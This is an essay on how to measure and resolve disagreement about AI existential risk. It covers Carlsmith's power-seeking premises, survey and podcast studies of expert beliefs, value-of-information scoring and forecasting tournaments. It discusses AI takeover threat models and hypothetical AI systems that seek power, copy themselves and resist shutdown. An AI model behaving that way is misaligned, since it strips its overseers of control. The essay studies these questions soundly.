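Many beliefs rest on a lot of small reasons, and someone who holds such a belief can truthfully say that she has no crux. Suppose Bob puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, while Alice starts from odds of 1 to 99 and has ten independent pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. She ends at 37%. If Bob persuades her that one of the ten is worthless, she falls only to 28%. If he persuades her that five are worthless, she is still at 7%.

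*A Taxonomy of Cruxes* uses the term "conjunctive crux" for a set of considerations like this, which would change the person's mind together but not individually. Sabien sensibly advises people who each have something like "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient" to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best, but this isn't much of a method.

A looser procedure suits these cases better. Each person lists their strongest considerations, and the two start with the one that would most change someone's view and about which that person is least certain. When the discussion stops being productive, they move on to the next. They should expect each topic to shift someone's credence by a few points at most. For a question as large as extinction, this is probably more realistic than looking for one hidden belief that explains the whole disagreement. The procedure also works when the two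 people have different cruxes. Warnings might be a crux for Alice, while Bob's view depends on whether AI systems will have goals at all. Both topics are worth discussing even though neither is a double crux.

### Carlsmith's six premises

People can do some of this sorting before they meet by using a written argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which splits the case for concern into six premises. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

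| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing damage of perhaps over $1 trillion | 65% |
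| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises makes it easy to see where two people disagree. Imagine a sceptic who accepts Carlsmith's figures except on the third, fourth and fifth premises, where he gives 10%, 30% and 10%. His total is 0.15%, about 35 times lower than Carlsmith's. The third and fifth premises each contribute a factor of 4 to that gap, and the fourth a factor of about 2. So he and Carlsmith should discuss how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop a dangerous one, rather than when advanced AI will arrive. Two people can also agree on 5% overall while disagreeing on every premise, which a survey of totals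 alone would miss.

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report, in which other researchers gave their own estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, arrived at a total above 75%, while the philosopher David Thorstad's total was below one in 100,000.

Soares's estimate of above 75% requires an average of at least 95% across the six premises (using the geometric mean, because the probabilities are multiplied), so Soares must have been close to certain at nearly every step. Carlsmith averaged 61%. Thorstad's estimate of below one in 100,000 requires an average under 15%, so Thorstad must either have strongly doubted several steps or thought one of them almost impossible. Thorstad has since criticised the report's case for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to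 gain power and avoid being switched off. The third premise relies on that idea, so Soares and Thorstad have at least one specific point to argue about.

### Do long chains make the answer too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, thinks this way of estimating produces numbers that are too low, and calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A chance of roughly 50% at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

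Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises can give too low a total in several ways. People dislike giving any premise more than 90%, and six premises at 90% multiply to only 53%. If an author splits the same story into ten steps at 90%, the total drops to 35%.

People also forget to condition each estimate on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, people have made dangerous systems, used them anyway and failed to prevent the harm. Somebody who pictures today's world will give too low a probability. In Silver's case, a candidate who had survived four stages was stronger than most people had thought, so people should have raised their estimate of his chances at the fifth.

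If one premise in the chain is false, the argument fails, but people might still cause a catastrophe with AI in a way that the chain leaves out.

The reply is that multiplying is correct so long as the numbers are honest estimates. A story with six necessary parts is never more likely than its least likely part. Psychologists have found that people often make the opposite mistake, judging a detailed story more probable than a vague one because it is easier to picture. Anyone who thinks 5% is too low should be able to say which premise should have a higher probability, or which route to catastrophe has been left out.

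Reviewers can check an estimate built from a chain of premises in two ways. They can write down an overall probability before they see the premises, then explain any large difference between it and the product of the premises' probabilities. They can also build the chain in the other direction, listing everything that has to go right for humanity to come through safely. Soares argued in 2022 that this second list is the longer one. If someone's chain for disaster gives 5% and their chain for safety gives 20%, at least one of them is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

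A map is a better fit than a chain when hypotheses support each other in several ways. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew one in 2019 for *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*, with boxes for claims, such as that AI progress will jump suddenly, and arrows showing which claims support which. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project rebuilt their map in modelling software so that people could eventually attach probabilities to the boxes, but its 2022 report was mostly about the map's structure. Such maps help people remember considerations they had forgotten, but the probabilities are usually hard to get, because a map with dozens of boxes needs dozens of conditional probabilities and few experts will supply them.

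### What 111 experts knew and believed

A few people can use double crux or Carlsmith's premises to examine their views closely. A survey can show which beliefs go together across a whole research community. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was on.

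To choose his questions, Field took 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments about existential risk, used a language model to extract their objections, and turned the most common into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

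| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they think fears about it are exaggerated. People in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own.

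The last row doesn't fit this picture very well. Safety researchers and everyone else gave nearly the same answer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but they disagreed widely about whether people can turn off a misbehaving system. If that holds up, a safety researcher who tries to persuade a colleague that AI will want to survive is mostly arguing for something the colleague already partly believes. It would be more useful for them to discuss why the off switch might fail.

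The survey also shows how little we can learn from a single question. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### Are the sceptics just uninformed?

Field's most quoted finding is that the people least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned. He asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from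 not knowing the research.

People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI read about it. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that doubters reject astrology because they know too little about it. In Field's data, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue just as fairly that concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

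Part of the pattern might come from including safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are worried about AI. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. About 26 people knew the term "scalable oversight", so the 15% who trusted the off switch were four people. Even if all ten or so safety researchers were among the 26 and none were among the four, removing them would leave four out of 16, or 25%, which is still well below 41%. But a result that depends on four people could easily disappear in a larger sample, and the calculation doesn't exclude academics who read about safety because they were already anxious.

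As a better test, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. If sceptics were unconcerned only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance.

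This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. 87 people got past the reading, or roughly 22 per passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature. A fairer test would teach the material properly to a random half of a group of sceptics, check that they had understood it, and ask them again some months later. It would also teach concerned researchers the best sceptical work, to see whether knowledge changes people's views in both directions.

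The mix of people who replied may also have skewed the results. Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, and Field notes that people already interested in safety may have been keener to take part. Sceptics who know the arguments well and are tired of them may have been especially likely to ignore the invitation, and their absence would make scepticism look less informed than it is.

### Extracting the premises from podcasts

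People who won't answer a survey may explain their views in a three-hour podcast interview. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and broke them into conclusions and premises. A third model compared the two outputs and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

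Next, the models paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one. Of the 9,182 pairs, they kept the 7,526 that no one could consistently hold, and looked for premises that contradicted each other. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled.

For example, the models found seven contradictions between Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and prominent sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of catastrophe. Three of the contradictions were roots. LeCun, unlike Yampolskiy, expects capability to arrive gradually enough for developers to add safeguards as they go. LeCun also thinks good AI systems could be used against rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance after an existential failure. For the same reason, they disagree about whether the history of technology, in which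 countermeasures have always been found, is any guide. Their clashing analogies, LeCun's turbojets that grew safer with each design and Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine, depend on the first root, so arguing about the analogies would be a waste of time.

Across all the existential-risk pairs, Koçak and colleagues compared what the two sides disagreed about with what they talked about (definitions make up the small remainder):

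| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The two sides disagree mostly about how AI would behave and what will happen, and much less about what is good. Koçak and colleagues note that a months-long project that brought opposing forecasters together reached a similar conclusion. This matters because evidence can change people's causal beliefs, but they need to negotiate when their values clash.

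Podcast guests may leave their values unstated. The models also inferred unstated premises, and classed 42% of the value premises as implicit. When the researchers applied the method to AI companionship, values appeared among the disagreements more often than expected, though that debate was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. So the method can probably find value conflicts, but many of the values are the models' guesses, and the models may have chosen the most agreeable ones.

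The method also deals poorly with disagreements about what should count as evidence. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, told Fridman that existential-risk arguments yield no testable predictions and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, a position much like those in the burden-of-proof dispute described earlier. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types have no separate place for such disagreements, which they file under values.

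The material has other limits. The 7,526 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs, so Koçak and colleagues widened their error margins. Two doctoral students first extracted the arguments from thirty of the guests' summaries on their own, then judged the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from the same summaries. They accepted 196 without reservation, found nothing invented and reported one missing conclusion. But the models had written those summaries, and the students checked only the extraction of the arguments, not the later steps in which models decided what contradicted what.

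Even a perfect list of contradictions wouldn't show which ones are cruxes. In the models' reconstruction, LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, while Yampolskiy's argument is a single connected structure. LeCun might lose one route entirely and stay as confident as before, but nobody asked him, and only he can say whether he would.

### Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of long written conversations in which people could ask each other that. Yudkowsky argued with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher less pessimistic than he was, and with Paul Christiano. All three took the risk seriously and knew the literature well, so unfamiliarity can't explain their disagreement.

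Yudkowsky and Ngo found their main difference fairly quickly. Both wondered whether people could use advanced AI to make the world safe from advanced AI, for instance by having it do the necessary research. Ngo thought a system might be good enough at science to help a great deal without pursuing goals of its own in the outside world. Yudkowsky thought any system that could find working plans for such hard problems would be dangerous, even if its makers meant it only to answer questions. Their disagreement is close to the split between tools and agents in Field's survey, but much more precise, because both men accepted that AI could become an agent and disagreed about whether a useful AI could avoid becoming one.

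They then got stuck. Yudkowsky's view rested on a general theory of what effective planning involves. Ngo asked what the theory had predicted in advance that others hadn't. Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that people come to see the strength of such a theory by working through many examples, and that a list of successful predictions was the wrong thing to ask for. Their disagreement had shifted from AI to how to judge a theory, and they had no agreed way to settle that.

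Yudkowsky and Christiano differed on whether AI progress would be gradual, which the models also identified as the root of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. In 2018 Christiano had put the question in measurable form by asking whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected that it would, and that people would therefore live with very powerful AI for some years before the most dangerous kind arrived. Yudkowsky thought AI might change the economy rather little until a sudden leap.

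This is an excellent crux because it is clear, Christiano and Yudkowsky both cared about it, and it affects how much warning humanity would get. But the answer might come too late to be useful. They spent a long time looking for something they could bet on sooner, which was surprisingly difficult because their expectations for the next few years were so similar. They eventually settled on whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Both treated the bet as only slight evidence about the larger question, because a system could win a medal under either man's picture of the future.

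## How can one measure whether a crux is any good?

Christiano and Yudkowsky had one question that mattered a great deal to both of them but might not be answered until too late, and another that would be answered early but would hardly change either man's mind. They compared the two intuitively. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how useful a question is, in a project where sceptical and concerned forecasters worked together to find questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, that would change their views on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project's two measures. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person should expect their view to change on learning the answer to a question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people should expect the answer to narrow or widen the gap between their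 views.

### Value of information

Suppose Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The possible crux is whether, by 2030, AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. She thinks this is 35% likely, and if it happened she would go up to 28%. Her credence if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers, because her two possible future credences, weighted by their chances, must average out to her present one:

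0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%, so x = 15.7%

VOI needs a measure of how big each move is. Rosenberg and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

KL = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

It has a practical meaning. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If 28% is the right credence after the news, the divergence is how much better Alice will score, on average, by saying 28% than by sticking to 20%. In base-10 logarithms that move comes to

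0.28 × log(0.28 / 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 / 0.80) = 0.00797

and the fall to 15.7% comes to 0.00267. VOI is the average of the two, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each is:

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

This number means little until we know how large it could have been. The best imaginable question for Alice is the main question itself, answered by an infallible oracle. Its VOI is the entropy of her present credence, a measure of how uncertain she is:

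−(0.20 × log 0.20 + 0.80 × log 0.80) = 0.217

So the crux gives Alice 2.08% of the most that any question could. This is its percent of maximum.

The scale gives low scores even to questions that could change her estimate substantially. This one scores only 2%, though one answer would raise her estimate by two-fifths. A question with a 20% chance of tripling her estimate to 60%, and an 80% chance of halving it to 10%, would still score only 21%.

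Percent of maximum matters most when comparing the camps. Someone at 25% has a maximum VOI of 0.24, while someone at 0.1% has a maximum of 0.0034, about 70 times less, because they are already nearly certain. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many of their forecasters gave very low numbers, and they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is smaller for the first change (0.00017) than for the second (0.0015). The sceptic's change is larger only as a share of the maximum, at 4.9% against 0.8%.

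Other measures can rank the same questions differently, as *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose Alice, still at 20%, can learn the answer to one of two questions. The first is equally likely to take her to 29% or 11%, a move of 9 points either way. The second has a 10% chance of taking her to 60% and would otherwise take her to 15.6%, an average move of 8 points. The first question is better by average points moved, but the second has the higher VOI, at 0.019 against 0.011. Neither ranking is wrong, but anyone who publishes a list of top cruxes should say which measure produced it.

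### Strong cruxes and red flags

People often call an event a crux because it would change their mind completely if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would make people much more worried, and a green flag if it would make them much less worried, however unlikely it is. Value of information (VOI) also accounts for how likely the event is.

An event might be capable of raising Alice's estimate from 20% to 60%, but have only a 0.5% chance, in her view, of happening by 2030. That 40-point rise is five times the one in the self-copying example. But the event almost certainly won't happen, and then her estimate will fall by a fifth of a point. The VOI is 0.0008, less than a fifth of the self-copying question's.

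Red flags are still worth writing down. For example, a regulator setting conditions for an emergency shutdown needs a list of alarming events, even though most will never occur. But red flags are poor cruxes for two researchers who want to learn something from the next few years, because most likely none of the events will happen and neither researcher will change their mind.

### Value of discrimination

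A question can have a high VOI for two people without reducing their disagreement, for instance if the answer would lead both to double their estimates. VOD compares their current disagreement with the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer.

To measure how far apart two credences a and b are, Rosenberg and colleagues add the divergence of a from b to the divergence of b from a. The sum simplifies to

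disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

Their ideal case has one person at 1% and another at 40% who agree completely about what "transformative" economic growth by 2030 would mean. If we call them Bob and Alice, they believe the following:

| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, as things stand | 1% | 40% |
| Transformative growth by 2030 | 1% | 44% |
| Catastrophe if growth is transformative | 90% | 90% |
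| Catastrophe if it isn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Their odds are 1 to 99 and 2 to 3, which differ by a factor of 66, so their disagreement is 0.39 × log 66 = 0.71. If growth is transformative it falls to zero. If it isn't, it falls to 0.005. To weight these outcomes we need one probability of transformative growth, and Bob and Alice have two. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives about 8%. Then

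VOD = 0.71 − (0.08 × 0 + 0.92 × 0.005) = 0.705

Dividing by the initial disagreement gives the percent of maximum, 99.3%, so Bob and Alice will have almost no disagreement left whatever happens to the economy.

A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, meaning the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 25% and would lower her estimate to 10% if researchers proved that some method keeps AI under control. She thinks such a proof is 20% likely. Bob puts the risk at 1%, thinks the proof is 1% likely, and wouldn't change his estimate either way. A proof would bring them closer, but probably nobody will find one. If nobody does, Alice's estimate rises to 29% and Bob's stays at 1%. Their VOD is −0.06, or −17% of their present disagreement.

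The formula implies that a crux can only be convergent if the two people disagree about how likely it is. Suppose Alice and Bob both think it is 35% likely. Each person's possible future credences, weighted at 35% and 65%, average out to their present one. The average difference between Alice and Bob is therefore the same as the difference now, and learning the answer can't be expected to shrink it. (The logarithmic measure behaves the same way.) In the ideal case under this formula, the two agree about what growth would mean but disagree sharply about whether it will come, which is the double crux from the CFAR workshops.

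It also means that each of them expects the other to update more. Bob is 99% sure that growth will be ordinary and that Alice will come down to 0.7%. Alice thinks there is a 44% chance that Bob will go up to 90%. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this by combining one person's updates with the other's probability for the crux. Bob should expect to gain 0.019 from the answer if he uses his own probability, but 0.73, nearly 40 times as much, if he uses Alice's. They note that a large difference of this kind is an opportunity for a bet.

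### How far can anyone expect to move?

The rule that gave Alice her 15.7% applies to anything a person might learn. Her expected future credence must equal her present credence. If she expected next year's evidence to leave her at 25% on average, she would have no reason to say 20% today.

This sets a limit on how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Let Bob's credence be 0.1%, and let r be the chance he gives to ever reaching 1% or more. Those cases alone contribute at least r × 1% to his average future credence, and the others can't contribute less than nothing. So

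r × 1% ≤ 0.1%, which gives r ≤ 10%

He can give the full 10% only if his credence would drop to zero in every other case. The chance of his credence ever reaching 20% is at most 0.5%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) states the general rule that nobody should give more than a 1-in-x chance to their credence rising x-fold.

The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone at 20% can consistently see about an 80% chance of falling to 0.1%, as long as she would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. So a researcher who hopes that some test in 2030 will settle the argument should think about how it would do so. A sceptic at 0.1% must consider his own conversion very unlikely, whatever the test, or his number should already be higher. If he is right, the camps will mostly converge because several years without alarming evidence have made the other side less worried.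 Alice can still expect Bob to change his mind, since the limit applies only to what people expect of themselves.

The rule allows people to predict which way their view will probably move. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, which makes 42% overall. This person should think it 80% likely that they will become more worried. That is consistent with the rule because the unlikely fall of 32 points balances the likely rise of 8. Similarly, someone who thinks that powerful AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, should expect their worry to grow for a while as it gets closer.

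Carlsmith used the same reasoning to find a mistake of his own. His six premises had given a 5% chance of catastrophe, with a 65% chance that people would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070. Together these figures imply that when such systems became possible, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding a catastrophe. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, so 5% was too low.

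One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project reasoned in a similar way. He noticed that he gave himself about a 50% chance of changing his forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, so he raised it tenfold. His forecast was inconsistent with that expectation, but he could also have resolved this by keeping the forecast and accepting that seven quiet years ought to lower it.

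The rule is a good check on forecasts but a poor reason to stick to one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. By the rule, the chance of such a change was at most one in ten billion. But the person had blurted out both numbers under pressure and never had a worked-out credence. Many estimates of 0.1% are probably a little like this. If a sceptic jumps from 0.1% to 5%, either he has seen evidence that he thought had at most a 1-in-50 chance of appearing, or the old number was wrong. If the old number was wrong, Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and move on.

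### Conditional trees

VOI and VOD can be used to grade questions but not to generate them. To generate questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a structured interview in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events leading to a final outcome. The number on each link shows how much more or less likely the outcome becomes if the event happens. The links don't have to be causal.

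Interviewers spoke to 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then suggested events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They picked the best event, filled in the details and gave their new probability of extinction if it happened. Then they assumed it had happened and repeated the exercise for a later date, and again for a third. The 10% threshold was meant to exclude red flags (dramatic but improbable events), though interviewees still tended to suggest them.

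The three interviewers and five colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough for a judge to settle, sometimes adjusting a threshold or dropping a condition to make the event less unlikely. Eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities needed to calculate VOI, and McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative (p = 0.025). The best of the 13, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

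The platform questions were a fairly weak comparison, because they were popular for being interesting in themselves, not for being clues to extinction. The factor of nine is also very rough, since it comes from only eight raters, all fairly sceptical. Still, the result suggests that forecasters who want good cruxes should ask for them directly rather than assume that the most discussed questions will do.

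The method takes a lot of work, which AI could reduce by generating the questions. Dai and colleagues tested this on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Eight language models each proposed a smaller question that should be answered within a given 30-day period, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when the answer came. Stronger models did better, but even the best three only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

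### Where the scores can go wrong

All these scores depend on answers to conditional questions, which people can read in two ways. Asked "What would your estimate be if the US government regulated AI?", Alice might consider only the effect of regulation, with everything else unchanged (the causal reading), or she might consider what she would conclude about the world on hearing that regulation had passed (the evidential reading). Suppose she thinks that regulation would make AI safer, but that governments will only act if AI has become frightening. Her estimate might then go from 20% down to 15% on the causal reading, but up to 24% on the evidential reading. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants used the evidential reading. It is the right one for VOI, because the averaging rule doesn't hold for the causal reading. Under the evidential reading, a rise in someone's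 estimate shouldn't be taken as a sign that they think the policy is harmful.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data file has three numbers for each person and crux: the chance of catastrophe, the chance of the crux, and the chance of catastrophe if the crux happens. The researchers used these to calculate a fourth, the chance of catastrophe if the crux doesn't happen, as in Alice's case. When a crux is likely, this calculation magnifies small errors. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a crux at 90%. If she says the crux would move her to 21%, the fourth number is 11%. If she says 22%, it is 2%, and if she says 23%, it is −7%, which is impossible. Asking participants for the fourth number would expose these errors, and the institute's *voivod* software has a separate function for surveys that do. Participants also changed their overall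 estimates during the study, so one person's scores for two cruxes may start from different credences.

Even careful forecasters may picture different events when they answer the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned forecaster may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines a minor laboratory result that only technically fits the wording. The concerned forecaster then reports a large update and the sceptic a tiny one, so they appear to disagree about what the event would mean. A stricter definition would help, but each extra condition makes the event less likely, and a question with enough conditions becomes a red flag.

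Scores for single questions can't simply be added up either. Ten questions that each score 5% of the maximum might together remove at least half of Alice's uncertainty, or barely more than 5% if they are all signs of the same development. A question that has no value alone can also be important in combination with another. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%, but would lower it to 10% after an AI disaster that governments handled firmly and raise it to 30% after one that they ignored. If she thinks the two responses are equally likely, asking only whether a disaster will happen has a VOI of zero. The winning question in the conditional-trees study avoided this problem by asking about the deaths and the response together. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts on several cruxes at once. McCaslin and colleagues tried this with sets of four, but four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible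 combinations of answers, and few people have a considered opinion on all 16.

Finally, nobody can check a single crux's VOI afterwards because, as Dai and colleagues explain, it is an average over two possible worlds, only one of which will happen. Researchers can, however, check whether forecasters update as they said they would, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for 2030. For example, Bob might say he would raise his forecast from 0.1% to 1% if AI systems copied themselves and escaped shutdown. If that happens and he stays at 0.1%, the question was never much of a crux for him.

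## What happened when the two camps were brought together to argue?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid sceptical and concerned forecasters to argue with each other at length. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. The project that produced the crux scores followed in April and May 2023, involved far fewer people and covered only AI. Neither brought the camps close to agreement, and the organisers designed the 2023 project largely to find out why the tournament hadn't.

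### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

Ordinary forecasting tournaments pay people for being right, which works when the answer arrives within a year or two. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term questions are hard to find.

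On long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also offered prizes for good written explanations, to give participants a reason to share their best arguments.

The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first answered alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams, where the two groups could argue. Finally, each team saw another team's forecasts and reasons and could revise its own. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, while other accounts reverse the two figures. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the organisers took a separate median for each group.

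The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, their figures were 12% and 2.13%. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the hope was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and produce good predictions that both could accept. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

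The groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. Both were too slow, but a five-year difference is small beside a factor of eight on extinction. (Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.)

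The forecasters' failure to converge would be very odd if they were the ideal reasoners described in Aumann's theorem. Karger and colleagues think it is less odd if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they don't risk being proved wrong soon. They report that the forecasters most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

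This is fairly weak support. Someone who honestly believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain away, but people with all sorts of opinions overestimate how many others share them. The explanation also applies to both camps, since a forecaster who says 0.1% has no more reason to fear embarrassment before 2100 than one who says 30%.

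Critics had a simpler explanation, that the tournament had the wrong people or that they hadn't tried hard enough. Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for extinction risk, perhaps including AI experts who "make robot arms or something". He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Rosenberg and colleagues also quote two similar complaints. Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. Damien Laird thought teams posted fewer comments and messages as the months went by.

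### Eleven against eleven

The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the term "adversarial collaboration" and describes it as two people with competing views working towards a joint belief. In the version researchers now use, each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree in advance on what evidence would shift each side's view, often with a neutral umpire.

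For the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to give a risk above 10%. To find them, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

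Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and other material that its staff suggested. The two camps then debated for eight weeks on a private online forum. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when the argument turned combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from DeepMind.

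Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions on which each forecaster spent about ten minutes, and gave four questions about an hour each. All the cruxes were meant to shed light on one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Here is how the answers to that changed:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
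| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

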